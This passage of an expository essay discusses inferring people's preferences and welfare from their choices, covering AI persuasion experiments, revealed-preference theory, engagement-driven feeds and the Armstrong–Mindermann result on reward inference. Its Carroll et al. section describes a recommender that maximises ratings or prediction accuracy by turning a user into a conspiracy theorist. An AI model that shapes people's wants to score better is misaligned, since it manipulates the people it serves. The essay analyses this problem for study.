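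These results support Harari to some extent, but they depend on the kind of data the researchers had. They trained the investment-game network on people who had received random repayments, so the records contained thousands of small interventions and people's responses to them, which Anna's till receipts do not. Dezfouli and colleagues also warn that, even with better data, a network fitted to ordinary play may predict badly once an adversary creates situations that ordinary play never includes. In the game with two squares, the adversary did worse against people (70%) than against the network (76%), although the researchers suggest that differences between the two groups of participants may explain part of the gap. The players also had no reason to prefer the left square, whereas most choices that matter start from some existing preference.

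### Does persuasion depend on knowing the person?

Political campaigns and advertisers try to change people's existing preferences, and have long hoped that personal data would help. *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reported that adverts matched to people's personalities changed what they clicked on and bought. The researchers inferred personality from digital traces such as Facebook likes. Dean Eckles and other critics objected that Facebook's own software helped decide who saw which advert. If it showed the matched adverts to people who were already more likely to buy, sales would have been higher even if the matching had no effect. This is the same problem as with Anna's bicycle, because the adverts were not assigned entirely at random.

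Later work with language models has given conflicting results. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts a 2024 study by Matz and her colleagues, in which messages tailored to a psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, with a much larger study that found only small effects from personal data. In the larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people. Beckwith reports in *Study reveals 'levers' driving the political persuasiveness of AI chatbots* that extra training for persuasion and the instructions given to the model mattered most, rather than the model's size or its access to personal data. More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial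 intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, describes another study in which customised messages and long conversations did no better than a single basic argument.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding comparison between AI and human persuaders. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them which kind of partner they had. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed participants' ratings, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

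| Persuader | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

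The AI's main advantage seems to have been the amount it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. That figure describes groups, so it doesn't mean anyone could predict how much a particular listener would change their mind.

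The researchers can't tell why more claims help. One possibility they mention is that a longer list is more likely to include the argument that a particular listener finds convincing. Suppose there are 40 arguments for a policy and each listener would be convinced by only one of them. A persuader who knew which one would need to make only that argument. Without any knowledge of the listener, the chance of including it would be 30% with 12 different arguments and 92.5% with 37. If persuasion works like this, a persuader can make up for not knowing the listener by giving more arguments.

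Other results in the study also suggest that knowing the individual mattered less than supplying information. The researchers had told the AI to provide information, though it could still adapt to what people wrote. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the rest. But the persuaders and their listeners were strangers, and a friend or family doctor who knows the person might do better than either the debaters or the AI.

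The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, so the AI's success can't be attributed simply to better arguments. In Susser and colleagues' terms, offering someone true claims to weigh is persuasion, while deliberately feeding her false ones is deception and therefore manipulation. Listeners could hardly tell which they were getting, since their sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they had read was false.

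The effect also held for donations. In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence, even though their firm had spent years raising money for the same charity. The AI again relied on information, this time about what donations achieve.

Most of the change did not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen to 1.9 points, from 12.9 straight after the conversations, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The experiments don't show what would happen to someone who talked to the same system every day.

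### Systems that change what people want

A system that interacts with someone every day might change what she wants as well as what she does. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this possibility mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. A *reward function* is a numerical description of what an agent wants. Designers usually assume that a person has one fixed reward function, but Carroll and colleagues let it change, partly in response to the system.

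Their main example is a man called Bob, whose recommendation system can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he dislikes them, and rates being shown one at −100. Seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates the next at +100. If the system leaves him alone, he goes back to his original views. Suppose that being left alone counts as zero for the original Bob, and that the system adds up his ratings as he gives them. Showing him conspiracy theories on each of H occasions then earns

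−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2)

This is more than zero when there are three or more occasions, so the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one. The goal of getting high ratings over a long enough period is sufficient to produce this policy, even without any hostile intention.

Predictive accuracy can create a similar incentive. Suppose a system earns a point whenever Bob watches the video it predicted. With his original, varied tastes, he does so 60 times in 100. If he became a conspiracy theorist, he would watch every conspiracy video it predicted. Even if he ignored the first ten before his tastes changed, the system would score 90 out of 100. Its model of the original Bob would be no better. Unlike the borrowers who defaulted because of a bank's forecast, the new Bob would say he was getting what he wanted.

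To decide whether a system has influenced Bob, Carroll and colleagues compare how his wants develop with how they would have developed if the system had done nothing:

P(Bob's wants over time | system acts) ≠ P(Bob's wants over time | system does nothing)

This question is about an intervention, so records of satisfied users can't answer it. We also can't tell from the comparison whether the influence is good. Suppose Anna's assistant can block her card at the kiosk. She rates the block at −100 whenever she smoked the day before, and at +100 after a day without smoking. Without the block, she goes back to smoking. The numbers are the same as Bob's, but many people would welcome the influence on Anna and object to the influence on Bob.

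Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose which of a person's wants a system should serve, and find problems with all of them. A system that always served Bob's initial wants would leave him alone if he started with his original views, but if he started as a conspiracy theorist, it would try to keep him one, even if he later changed his mind. Using his final wants would be worse, because the system would have a strong incentive to shape them. A system that considered only the immediate result couldn't plan a long campaign of influence, but it could still choose clickbait, which gets a click now but makes people trust the recommendations less later.

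Carroll and colleagues also propose allowing influence only if every version of the person, judging by its own wants, would rate the result at least as good as the system doing nothing. This rule prevents a system from turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because the original Bob objects. But it also prevents Anna's assistant from blocking her card, because the Anna who smoked yesterday also objects.

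## Choice, preference and what is good for a person

Whether Anna's assistant should block her card depends on what is good for her. Working that out from her purchases means inferring her preferences from her choices, and then her welfare from her preferences. Economists have argued about both inferences since the 1930s. Designers of recommendation systems now build both into software when they treat a click as a sign that someone wanted to see an item and is better off for having seen it.

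### Revealed preference

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumer behaviour that needed no information about shoppers' minds. On this approach, which economists now call *revealed preference*, someone who takes an apple when she could have had cake reveals that she prefers the apple. A theory like this would fit any behaviour at all unless it ruled something out, so it includes a consistency condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference:

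If a person picks x from one menu that contains both x and y, she never picks y from another menu that contains both.

Say a café offers Anna an apple or cake on Monday, and she takes the apple. On Tuesday it also has oranges. She can take the apple again or try an orange, but taking the cake would break the condition, because the apple is still on the menu. If she meets the condition on every menu, an economist can describe her choices with a single ranking and use it to predict what she will take from a new combination of the same foods.

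The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected to this theory in several papers. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he considers a polite guest who wants as large an apple as possible but never takes the largest. Offered a small apple and a medium one, she takes the small one. If the host adds a large apple, she takes the medium one. Her choices break the weak axiom, since the small and medium apples were on both menus, even though she follows the same rule both times.

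An economist could save the axiom by treating "the medium apple when it is the largest" and "the medium apple when there is a larger one" as different options. But if every change in the menu creates new options, no set of choices can be inconsistent. The economist therefore has to decide which changes matter to the guest, and that requires knowing about her manners. Sen concluded that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's aims or values. He had argued in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) that economists accept the axiom because it seems reasonable for someone who has preferences, rather than because they have tested it.

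In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen added that people sometimes choose out of *commitment*, doing something because they think they should, even if another option would be better for them. Anna would be acting out of commitment if she hated going near the kiosk but went to buy a packet for a friend because she had promised.

In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), the philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that inferring a person's preferences from her choices requires knowing her beliefs. Suppose Anna wants sparkling water and takes a green bottle from the fridge, thinking it is sparkling. It contains still water, and the sparkling water is in the blue bottle beside it. Someone who knows only what was in the bottles would wrongly infer that she prefers still water. Hausman therefore defines a preference as a judgement, in which a person ranks one option above another after considering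 everything she thinks is relevant.

Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that beliefs matter but includes them in the description of the options. Anna chose "the bottle she thought was sparkling" over "the bottle she thought was still", and her preference can still be a pattern in her choices among options described this way. A critic might reply that it is hard to find out what she thought about the bottles without assuming something about what she wanted. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers a different complaint, that "she chose it because she prefers it" explains nothing if preferring only means choosing. Vredenburgh argues that a theory can explain choices by showing that many of them fit one pattern, without identifying their causes.

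If these defences succeed, a model that predicts all of Anna's choices, described as she sees them, has captured her preferences, because "preference" now means the pattern in those choices. But that makes it much less clear why satisfying her preferences should be good for her.

### When getting what you prefer is bad for you

People can prefer something because they are wrong about it. Anna might switch to herbal cigarettes because she believes they are harmless, although their smoke, like tobacco smoke, contains tar and carbon monoxide. Smoking them would satisfy her preference but harm her.

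Preferences can also adapt to what is available. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster called such preferences adaptive in *Sour Grapes* (1983), and Sen has made a similar point about people in lasting poverty, who may learn to want very little. A model could accurately predict such a person's choices, but a system that served her preferences would give her only the little she asks for.

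People sometimes knowingly choose against their own interests, for instance by giving away money they need. Hausman concludes that a person's welfare does not consist in satisfying her preferences, even ones that are rational and well informed. Her preferences are still usually good evidence about her welfare, because people mostly choose with their own good in mind and have reasonable beliefs about it.

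A person's choices are harder to use as evidence when they conflict. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which Read and van Leeuwen asked workers to choose a free snack for delivery a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack than workers who chose after lunch for the same delivery time. In another experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12.

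It seems irrational for the value people put on a mug to depend so much on how the experimenter describes the offer. But this doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low, or whether an apple is a better choice than a Mars bar. Other mistakes are easier to identify. For example, some people pay more than they need to for the same electricity because the tariffs are complicated, and hardly anyone would say they prefer the higher price.

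### Welfare from choices alone

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to assess welfare without deciding which of a person's conflicting choices shows what she really wants. They separate the options from the circumstances in which she chooses, such as the time of day or the wording of the offer, and use only comparisons that survive every change of circumstances. Roughly:

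x P* y if the person never picks y when x is available

Here P* means "is unambiguously chosen over". Suppose Anna always chooses an apple over a stale biscuit, and a Mars bar over a stale biscuit. Between the apple and the Mars bar, she chooses the apple after lunch and the Mars bar in the late afternoon. Under P*, the apple and the Mars bar both rank above the biscuit, but neither ranks above the other.

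P* can't form a cycle, provided that the person also chooses from menus containing all the options involved. If an apple ranked above a biscuit, a biscuit above crisps and crisps above an apple, Anna couldn't choose any of them from a plate with all three, because each would rank below another. Bernheim and Rangel show that P* makes as many comparisons as possible without contradicting a choice, but they acknowledge that it leaves some options unranked.

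Those may be the options that matter most. If Anna's app asks her every evening whether to block her card at the kiosk the next day, and every morning whether to lift the block, and she always agrees, P* can't show whether the block is good for her. If the app also offered to charge her a pound for nothing, and she always refused, P* would at least rule out that charge.

To get more rankings, Bernheim and Rangel suggest excluding choices a person made when something impaired her ability to pay attention, process information or carry out her plans. Craving may impair Anna in the morning, in which case we should keep the block. Or she may choose badly in the evening, when she has just smoked and can't imagine how strong the craving will be. A list of her choices can't settle this, though evidence about her attention or memory might help.

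### The inner rational agent

Many behavioural economists try to work out what a person would choose if she made no mistakes, which Infante and colleagues call *preference purification*. In one example they discuss, a doctor must treat an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey about risky treatments. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed estimating how much the patient distorts probabilities and overweights losses, correcting the patient's stated preferences for both effects, and using the corrected preferences to choose the treatment.

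Infante and colleagues object that this assumes an *inner rational agent*, a consistent chooser hidden beneath a person's psychological errors. They test the idea by imagining Joe, who picks cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but also perfect information, attention, intelligence and self-control. They ask whether the display would still affect SuperReasoner's choice.

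SuperReasoner, an imagined version of Joe who makes no errors of reasoning, could still choose between cake and fruit according to which is in front of him. He knows exactly how much Joe would enjoy the cake and how much healthier the fruit is, but there may be no correct way to weigh enjoyment against health. If his reasons don't settle the choice, he can follow his inclination without making a mistake. If rationality required him always to have a ranking, he would have to invent one, and there would be no reason to think Joe already had it.

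*The Econ within or the Econ above*, a later article, defends purification by distinguishing the process of reasoning from the coherence of its results. Purified preferences could then be a more coherent version of a person's actual preferences, without a hidden reasoner producing them. This answers the objection that the inner agent is bad psychology, but not obviously the objection about SuperReasoner, because a person could value a mug at $3.12 or at $7.12 and be perfectly coherent either way.

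### Engagement and what users want

Online platforms face this problem on a large scale, since they know a lot about what people click on and very little about whether it does them any good. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

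In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side. After each item, there is a probability p that the impulsive side makes her go on to the next one, whatever the thoughtful side wants. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's *moreishness*. The thoughtful side gets an average value v from each item while it is still interested, and it stays interested after each item with probability q. Every item also costs her W, the value of what she could be doing instead. If she visits at all, then on average:

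items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value of the visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the time when her thoughtful side is interested, and the second covers the time when it has had enough but the impulsive side keeps scrolling. With v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, making the content more moreish has these effects:

| Moreishness (p) | Average items viewed | Average value to the user |
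|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

As the platform increases p, visits get longer until the user suddenly quits. The longest visits are worth nothing to her. The platform could also have reached an average of 15 items with p at zero by holding her interest for longer (q = 14/15), and each visit would then have been worth 7.5 to her. Average visit length is the same in both cases, so the platform can't use it to tell which kind of content it has.

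The platform in this model aims only to make its users happy, and its mistake comes from misreading their behaviour. Moreish content may also be more enjoyable, in which case making it more moreish can benefit users up to a point. However, Kleinberg and colleagues simply assume that the thoughtful side's preferences are the user's actual ones. That is reasonable for someone who regrets an evening of scrolling, but Infante and colleagues would ask why the thoughtful side should always have a consistent view, or the final say.

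*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what people engage with on Twitter, now X, and what they say they want. The researchers recruited 806 users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies, retweets and time spent looking. The researchers then mixed the two sets and asked users whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

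Overall, users rated the algorithm's tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent ones. But they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent political tweets. Its political tweets were much angrier, and the tweets it chose made users feel worse about their political opponents. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm led people to spend more time on the site, so they were spending more time with a feed whose political content they liked less. The effects on users' ratings are small, though, and the participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

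The researchers also re-ranked each user's roughly 20 tweets by what the user had said about them. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other side and tweets attacking the user's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without such hostility greatly reduced it without showing users more from their own side. These results may not hold for a whole platform, because each feed was drawn from so few tweets. But they suggest that what people say they want can also differ from what is good for them and for others.

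### Reasons behind preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are the wrong place to start. AI researchers often infer them from choices by assuming that people usually pick what they want most but sometimes slip. The probability of choosing an option c is then proportional to an exponential:

P(c) ∝ exp(β × U(c))

U(c) is how much the person wants the option, and β is how reliably she acts on her wants. Anna buys cigarettes on 95 mornings in 100, which is 19 times as often as she doesn't, so exp(β × difference) = 19 and the difference in U is about 2.9/β. According to this formula, she wants to buy cigarettes, and the five mornings when she doesn't are slips. It fits her receipts perfectly and treats her attempts to quit as noise. (There is also a formal proof that behaviour alone can't separate what someone wants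 from how well she pursues it.)

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people's mistakes are systematic rather than random, and that a preference conveys little because it only ranks one option above another. People construct preferences from reasons and from values such as health, honesty or beauty. In their proposed model, a person evaluates the options by each value separately, then weighs the values against one another where possible, and finally decides. Sometimes the values can't be weighed. Someone choosing between a democratic country where they may be poor and a secure life in a country without political freedom may prefer neither option, yet not be indifferent between them.

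People's reasons for a choice also affect what they will do when their options change. For example, suppose Anna and her sister always take the train instead of flying, Anna because she is afraid of planes and her sister because of the emissions. Their travel records are identical. If an airline introduced an electric plane, Anna's sister might take it, but Anna wouldn't.

A defender of choice data can reply that researchers should collect more choices. Once the airline offers the electric plane, the sisters' behaviour will differ. Platforms could likewise look beyond clicks to whether people return the following week or install software to block the site. Statements also have problems. People can tell a researcher that they want fewer angry tweets without giving anything up, and Infante and colleagues note that people's judgements of their own happiness depend on what they happen to be thinking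 about. Bernheim adds in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* that identifying the aims underlying people's choices may require assumptions that nobody can verify.

These are good reasons to record many kinds of choice, but they don't resolve the conflict between Anna's evening and morning choices about her card. A model could predict both perfectly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to decisions people make after longer deliberation, which would favour the evening if that is when she thinks it through. But adopting that rule means taking a view on which of Anna's choices express what she thinks is worth wanting, and she may not have made up her mind about that.

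## Why perfect prediction does not reveal what a person wants

The problem with Anna's card also arises when choices don't conflict, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They imagine an observer who already knows a person's *policy*, a description of what she would do in every situation, including those that never arise. He predicts every act correctly, so watching her can't teach him anything more. He still can't work out what she wants without assumptions about her that don't come from observation alone.

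### Planners and reward functions

The proof divides a person into two parts. Her *reward function*, R, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1 for how much she wants it. Her *planner*, p, is whatever turns those wants into behaviour, including her reasoning, biases and forgetfulness. In mathematical terms, a planner is a function that takes in a reward function and gives back a policy. A planner and a reward function are a *compatible pair* if together they produce the person's actual policy, π:

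p(R) = π

The observer can reject every pair that produces any other policy. But this doesn't eliminate a single reward function, because of the following theorem:

For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function, including R.

The problem doesn't depend on choosing one implausible planner. Suppose there are three possible reward functions: Anna wants cigarettes, wants to avoid them, or doesn't care. Her only possible policies are always buying and never buying. A planner assigns one of these policies to each reward function, so there are 2³ = 8 planners. Whatever Anna wants, she buys under four of the eight. If an observer initially treats all eight as equally likely, a purchase has a probability of 1/2 under every reward function, so he learns nothing about what she wants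 from seeing one. To learn anything, he has to consider some planners more likely than others before he observes her.

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. For example, doubling every number in a reward function doesn't change anyone's choices, but it does little harm because the ranking of the options also stays the same. If a person always chooses what is best for her, watching her in enough different environments can resolve most of the other ambiguities. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this doesn't work for someone who may be irrational, even though the observer they imagine knows what she would do in every environment.

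### Three readings of Anna

Some compatible pairs are very easy to construct. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three, which they call degenerate, and each of them fits any policy at all:

- A *greedy* planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward function gives 1 to whatever the person in fact does and 0 to everything else.
- An *anti-greedy* planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. The reward function gives −1 to whatever she in fact does and 0 to everything else.
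- An *indifferent* planner carries out her policy regardless of the reward function, which gives 0 to everything.

Suppose it is one of the 95 mornings when Anna buys cigarettes, and the council is considering closing the kiosk. No other shop is nearby, so she would have to go without.

| Planner | Reward for "buy" | Reward for "pass" | Predicted choice | Change in Anna's reward if the kiosk closes | Advice to the council |
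|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | Buy | −1 | Keep it open |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | Buy | +1 | Close it |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Buy | 0 | It makes no difference to her |

These are caricatures, but people do make similar claims about smokers, saying that they enjoy smoking, that they hate it but can't stop, or that it is just a habit. Each pair explains the five mornings when Anna passes in the same way as it explains the mornings when she buys, so her receipts are not evidence for any one pair over the others.

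Closing the kiosk for a week in a randomized experiment wouldn't distinguish the three pairs either. Such an experiment can show what causes Anna to buy, which is useful to anyone who wants to influence her. But her policy includes whatever she would do that week, such as writing an angry letter or thanking the council, and all three pairs predict it.

### The price of a wrong guess

An adviser who can't tell which reward function is right may have no cautious course of action that is acceptable under all of them, as Everitt and colleagues showed in 2017. Their result concerns *regret*, the gap between the best total reward available and the total reward that a course of action brings. Whatever the adviser does, the regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible.

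For instance, suppose Anna either wants cigarettes (1 for buying, −1 for passing) or wants to avoid them (−1 for buying, 1 for passing). If the council keeps the kiosk open and she wants to avoid them, she gets −1 when she could have had 1, so the regret is 2. Closing it also gives a regret of 2 if she wants them. If the council tosses a coin every morning to decide whether to open it, she gets 0 on average, so the regret is 1 in both cases, half of the maximum. No other plan guarantees a lower regret.

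The general reason is that the regret under R is the best total minus the actual total. Under the opposite reward function, −R, best and worst change places, so the regret is the actual total minus the worst. The two regrets therefore add up to

(best − actual) + (actual − worst) = best − worst

and at least one of them must be half of this or more. Since both R and −R fit Anna's policy, her behaviour can't show which case the adviser is in.

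### Why the simplest account does not help

Scientists often have several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an online essay by one of the theorem's authors, gives the example of a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. General relativity is simpler, but an engineer could use either theory because their predictions are identical. Choosing the right account matters much more for Anna, because accounts that make identical predictions lead to opposite advice about the kiosk.

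Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Suppose the shortest compatible pair takes a million bits. Running its planner on its reward function produces the policy, so a program for the policy might need only 100 more bits. Another 100 bits might be enough to turn the policy into an indifferent planner and add a reward function of zero. The indifferent pair is then at most 200 bits longer than the shortest pair, and similar arguments apply to the greedy and anti-greedy pairs.

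The usual way of applying Occam's razor halves a theory's probability for every extra bit, so even a difference of 200 bits in a million matters. If the reasonable account of Anna were the shortest one, it could easily be more probable than the indifferent pair. The argument therefore also requires the reasonable account to be longer than the degenerate ones.

Armstrong and Mindermann think a reasonable account of Anna's choices is more complex than the degenerate pairs, because it has to specify her biases. One well-known bias is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay. The account would have to include how strongly anchoring affects Anna and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no such details. In the greedy and indifferent pairs she never makes a mistake, and in the anti-greedy pair she always does.

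Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a description of a person's wants and biases must be longer than a description of their behaviour alone. A critic can reply that a full description of behaviour is enormous too, and that the shortest way to produce it may be to describe the person's wants and biases and work out the behaviour from them. In that case, including the biases would not make the description longer. Armstrong and Mindermann support their conjecture by citing people's long failure to find a simple method of deriving wants from behaviour, which they call indicative but not a proof.

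The critic's reply is less effective against a separate claim, that any reasonable account (p, R) has an opposite of almost the same length. In the opposite account, (−p, −R), the person wants the reverse and her planner reverses it back. The lengths are close because turning one account into the other takes only a couple of minus signs. A strict razor would still favour the shorter account, by a factor of about 1,000 if it is ten bits shorter (2¹⁰ = 1,024), but which one is shorter can depend on the programming language.

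The argument depends to some extent on the language. Someone could invent a language in which the symbol 0 stands for the reasonable account of Anna, and that account would then be the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, one that can express steps such as reversing a sign in short programs, but nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. NeurIPS (2018), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, published the referees' reports on the submitted version. One referee praised the argument about simplicity as new and important, but wanted an upper limit on the constant that measures how much these steps add to a program's length.

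Other definitions of simplicity have similar problems. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function doesn't exclude the indifferent pair, whose reward function is zero, and limiting only the complexity of the planner doesn't exclude the greedy pair. Counting a program's running time as well as its length also does little to favor the reasonable account, although for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs this result requires an extra assumption about what planners can take as input.

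### Agreeing on what counts as a mistake

Every day, people work out what others want, and their conclusions often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which wants are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. For example, assuming that nobody always does the opposite of what she wants excludes the anti-greedy pair. But other strange pairs remain, such as one in which Anna is greedy on weekdays and indifferent at weekends. Excluding them all means writing down much of what people take for granted about one another.

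Asking Anna what she wants would not settle the question. She says every evening that she wants to stop smoking, but saying so is one of the things she does, so the policy includes it and all three degenerate pairs predict it. To treat her words as a report of what she wants, the observer has to assume that she is sincere and knows what she wants. That is usually sensible, but it is an assumption about Anna's planner, and further predictions of what she will say can't confirm it.

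The assumptions also have to be right. A reader's comment on the essay about angels describes someone who drinks a lot of coffee but would prefer not to. An AI system should learn that drinking the coffee is a mistake. But if it can classify behaviour as a mistake, it might also conclude that people want heroin and are mistaken in never trying it, since they would probably enjoy it and keep taking it. Most people would reject this conclusion at once, but they would be relying on what they already believe about heroin and human welfare.

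People don't always agree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another experiment, participants disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An observer who relies on people's assumptions therefore has to decide whose assumptions to use, and when.

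The paper compares its result with David Hume's claim that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. The comparison is a little misleading, because what Anna wants is a fact about her, not about what she ought to do. A better comparison is measuring temperature by the height of mercury in a tube, which requires an assumption about how mercury responds to heat.

### Inferring biases and preferences together

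One way to supply the assumptions is to list the mistakes people are likely to make, and let an algorithm work out which mistakes and which preferences best explain their choices. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, a tendency to give too much weight to whatever is closest in time. In the simplest version, a person divides the value of an outcome by one plus its delay:

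felt value = value / (1 + delay)

Suppose smoking gives Anna pleasure worth 6 immediately and causes harm worth 10 the next day. The day before she would smoke, the pleasure feels like 6/2 = 3 and the harm like 10/3 ≈ 3.3, so she plans not to. When the moment comes, the pleasure feels like 6 and the harm like 10/2 = 5, so she smokes. An observer who knew that Anna discounts delayed outcomes in this way could infer from her broken plans that smoking is bad for her by her own standards, since 6 − 10 = −4.

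Evans and colleagues used a small map with restaurants. One character heads for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and goes in. She is *naive*, meaning that she doesn't foresee the temptation. A *sophisticated* character with similar preferences takes a longer route to avoid the shop. The algorithm starts with a probability for every combination of preferences, beliefs, type of planner, strength of discounting and randomness. It then raises the probability of combinations that make the observed route likely:

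P(combination | route) ∝ P(route | combination) × P(combination)

In one test, a character went to the donut shop twice and to the café once, by the long route. The algorithm gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café. A version without discounting inferred that she preferred donuts and could only treat the café trip as random. When the researchers showed the same trips to 50 people, 54% thought she preferred the café. The margin of error was seven points, so people may have been evenly split, but if they had only counted visits, we would expect nearly all of them to choose donuts.

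This works because the algorithm considers only a few kinds of planner. Its list doesn't include a planner that is right in the morning but exaggerates the harm of smoking the evening before, although such a planner could explain Anna's broken plans equally well. Comparing the algorithm with human judges doesn't test the list, because the judges probably share its assumptions. Evans and colleagues say that the field needs a standard other than people's judgements.

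Researchers have since added other kinds of error. *More Than Irrational* (2025) explains some irrational behaviour by imperfect memory, but it assumes that both the person and the algorithm know how the environment works. A list of such errors can also be wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no realistic model of how people's preferences lead to their behaviour will ever be completely accurate, except perhaps in very narrow domains. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong models led to large errors about what people wanted, and better models reduced those errors.

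Skalse and Abate also show that several reward functions can remain possible even when the observer knows the planner. If Anna always does what she wants most, she buys cigarettes whether she wants them slightly or desperately. Her mistakes might show how much she wants them. If she makes more mistakes when less is at stake, she would pass up cigarettes more often with a slight desire than with a desperate one. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a paper on training AI systems from human feedback, notes that a person's irrational behaviour can reveal more about her preferences than perfectly rational behaviour would, if her irrationality is modelled accurately.

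### Separating motives with more choices

Once the observer has settled on a kind of planner, more data can be very informative. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, studied choices between two ways of dividing money with a stranger. Someone who picks 3 each over 5 for herself and 1 for the stranger may care about the stranger's payoff or dislike unequal shares. A second choice, between 3 each and 3 for herself with 5 for the stranger, can separate these motives. She would take the unequal split if she cares about the stranger's payoff and the equal one if she dislikes inequality.

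The researchers turned payoffs into a single value, U, with separate weights for self-interest, altruism, envy and guilt. They used the same exponential rule as the formula in which Anna's attempts to quit counted as noise, but instead of multiplying U by β, they divided it by τ, a measure of how random the person's choices are. In 945 simulated pairings, an observer's estimates of another player's altruism had a correlation of 0.89 with the true values after 24 rounds. Most real people put reliably positive weight on a stranger's payoff, but about nine times as much on their own.

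The simulated players chose by the same kind of formula that the observers used, so the 0.89 shows that the method works when its assumptions are true. Stanley and colleagues assume that people are more likely to choose what they value more, by allowing τ to range only from 0.02 to 4. This range excludes a person with reversed values and a negative τ. That person would make exactly the same choices, because reversing the sign of both U and τ leaves U/τ, and so every probability, unchanged.

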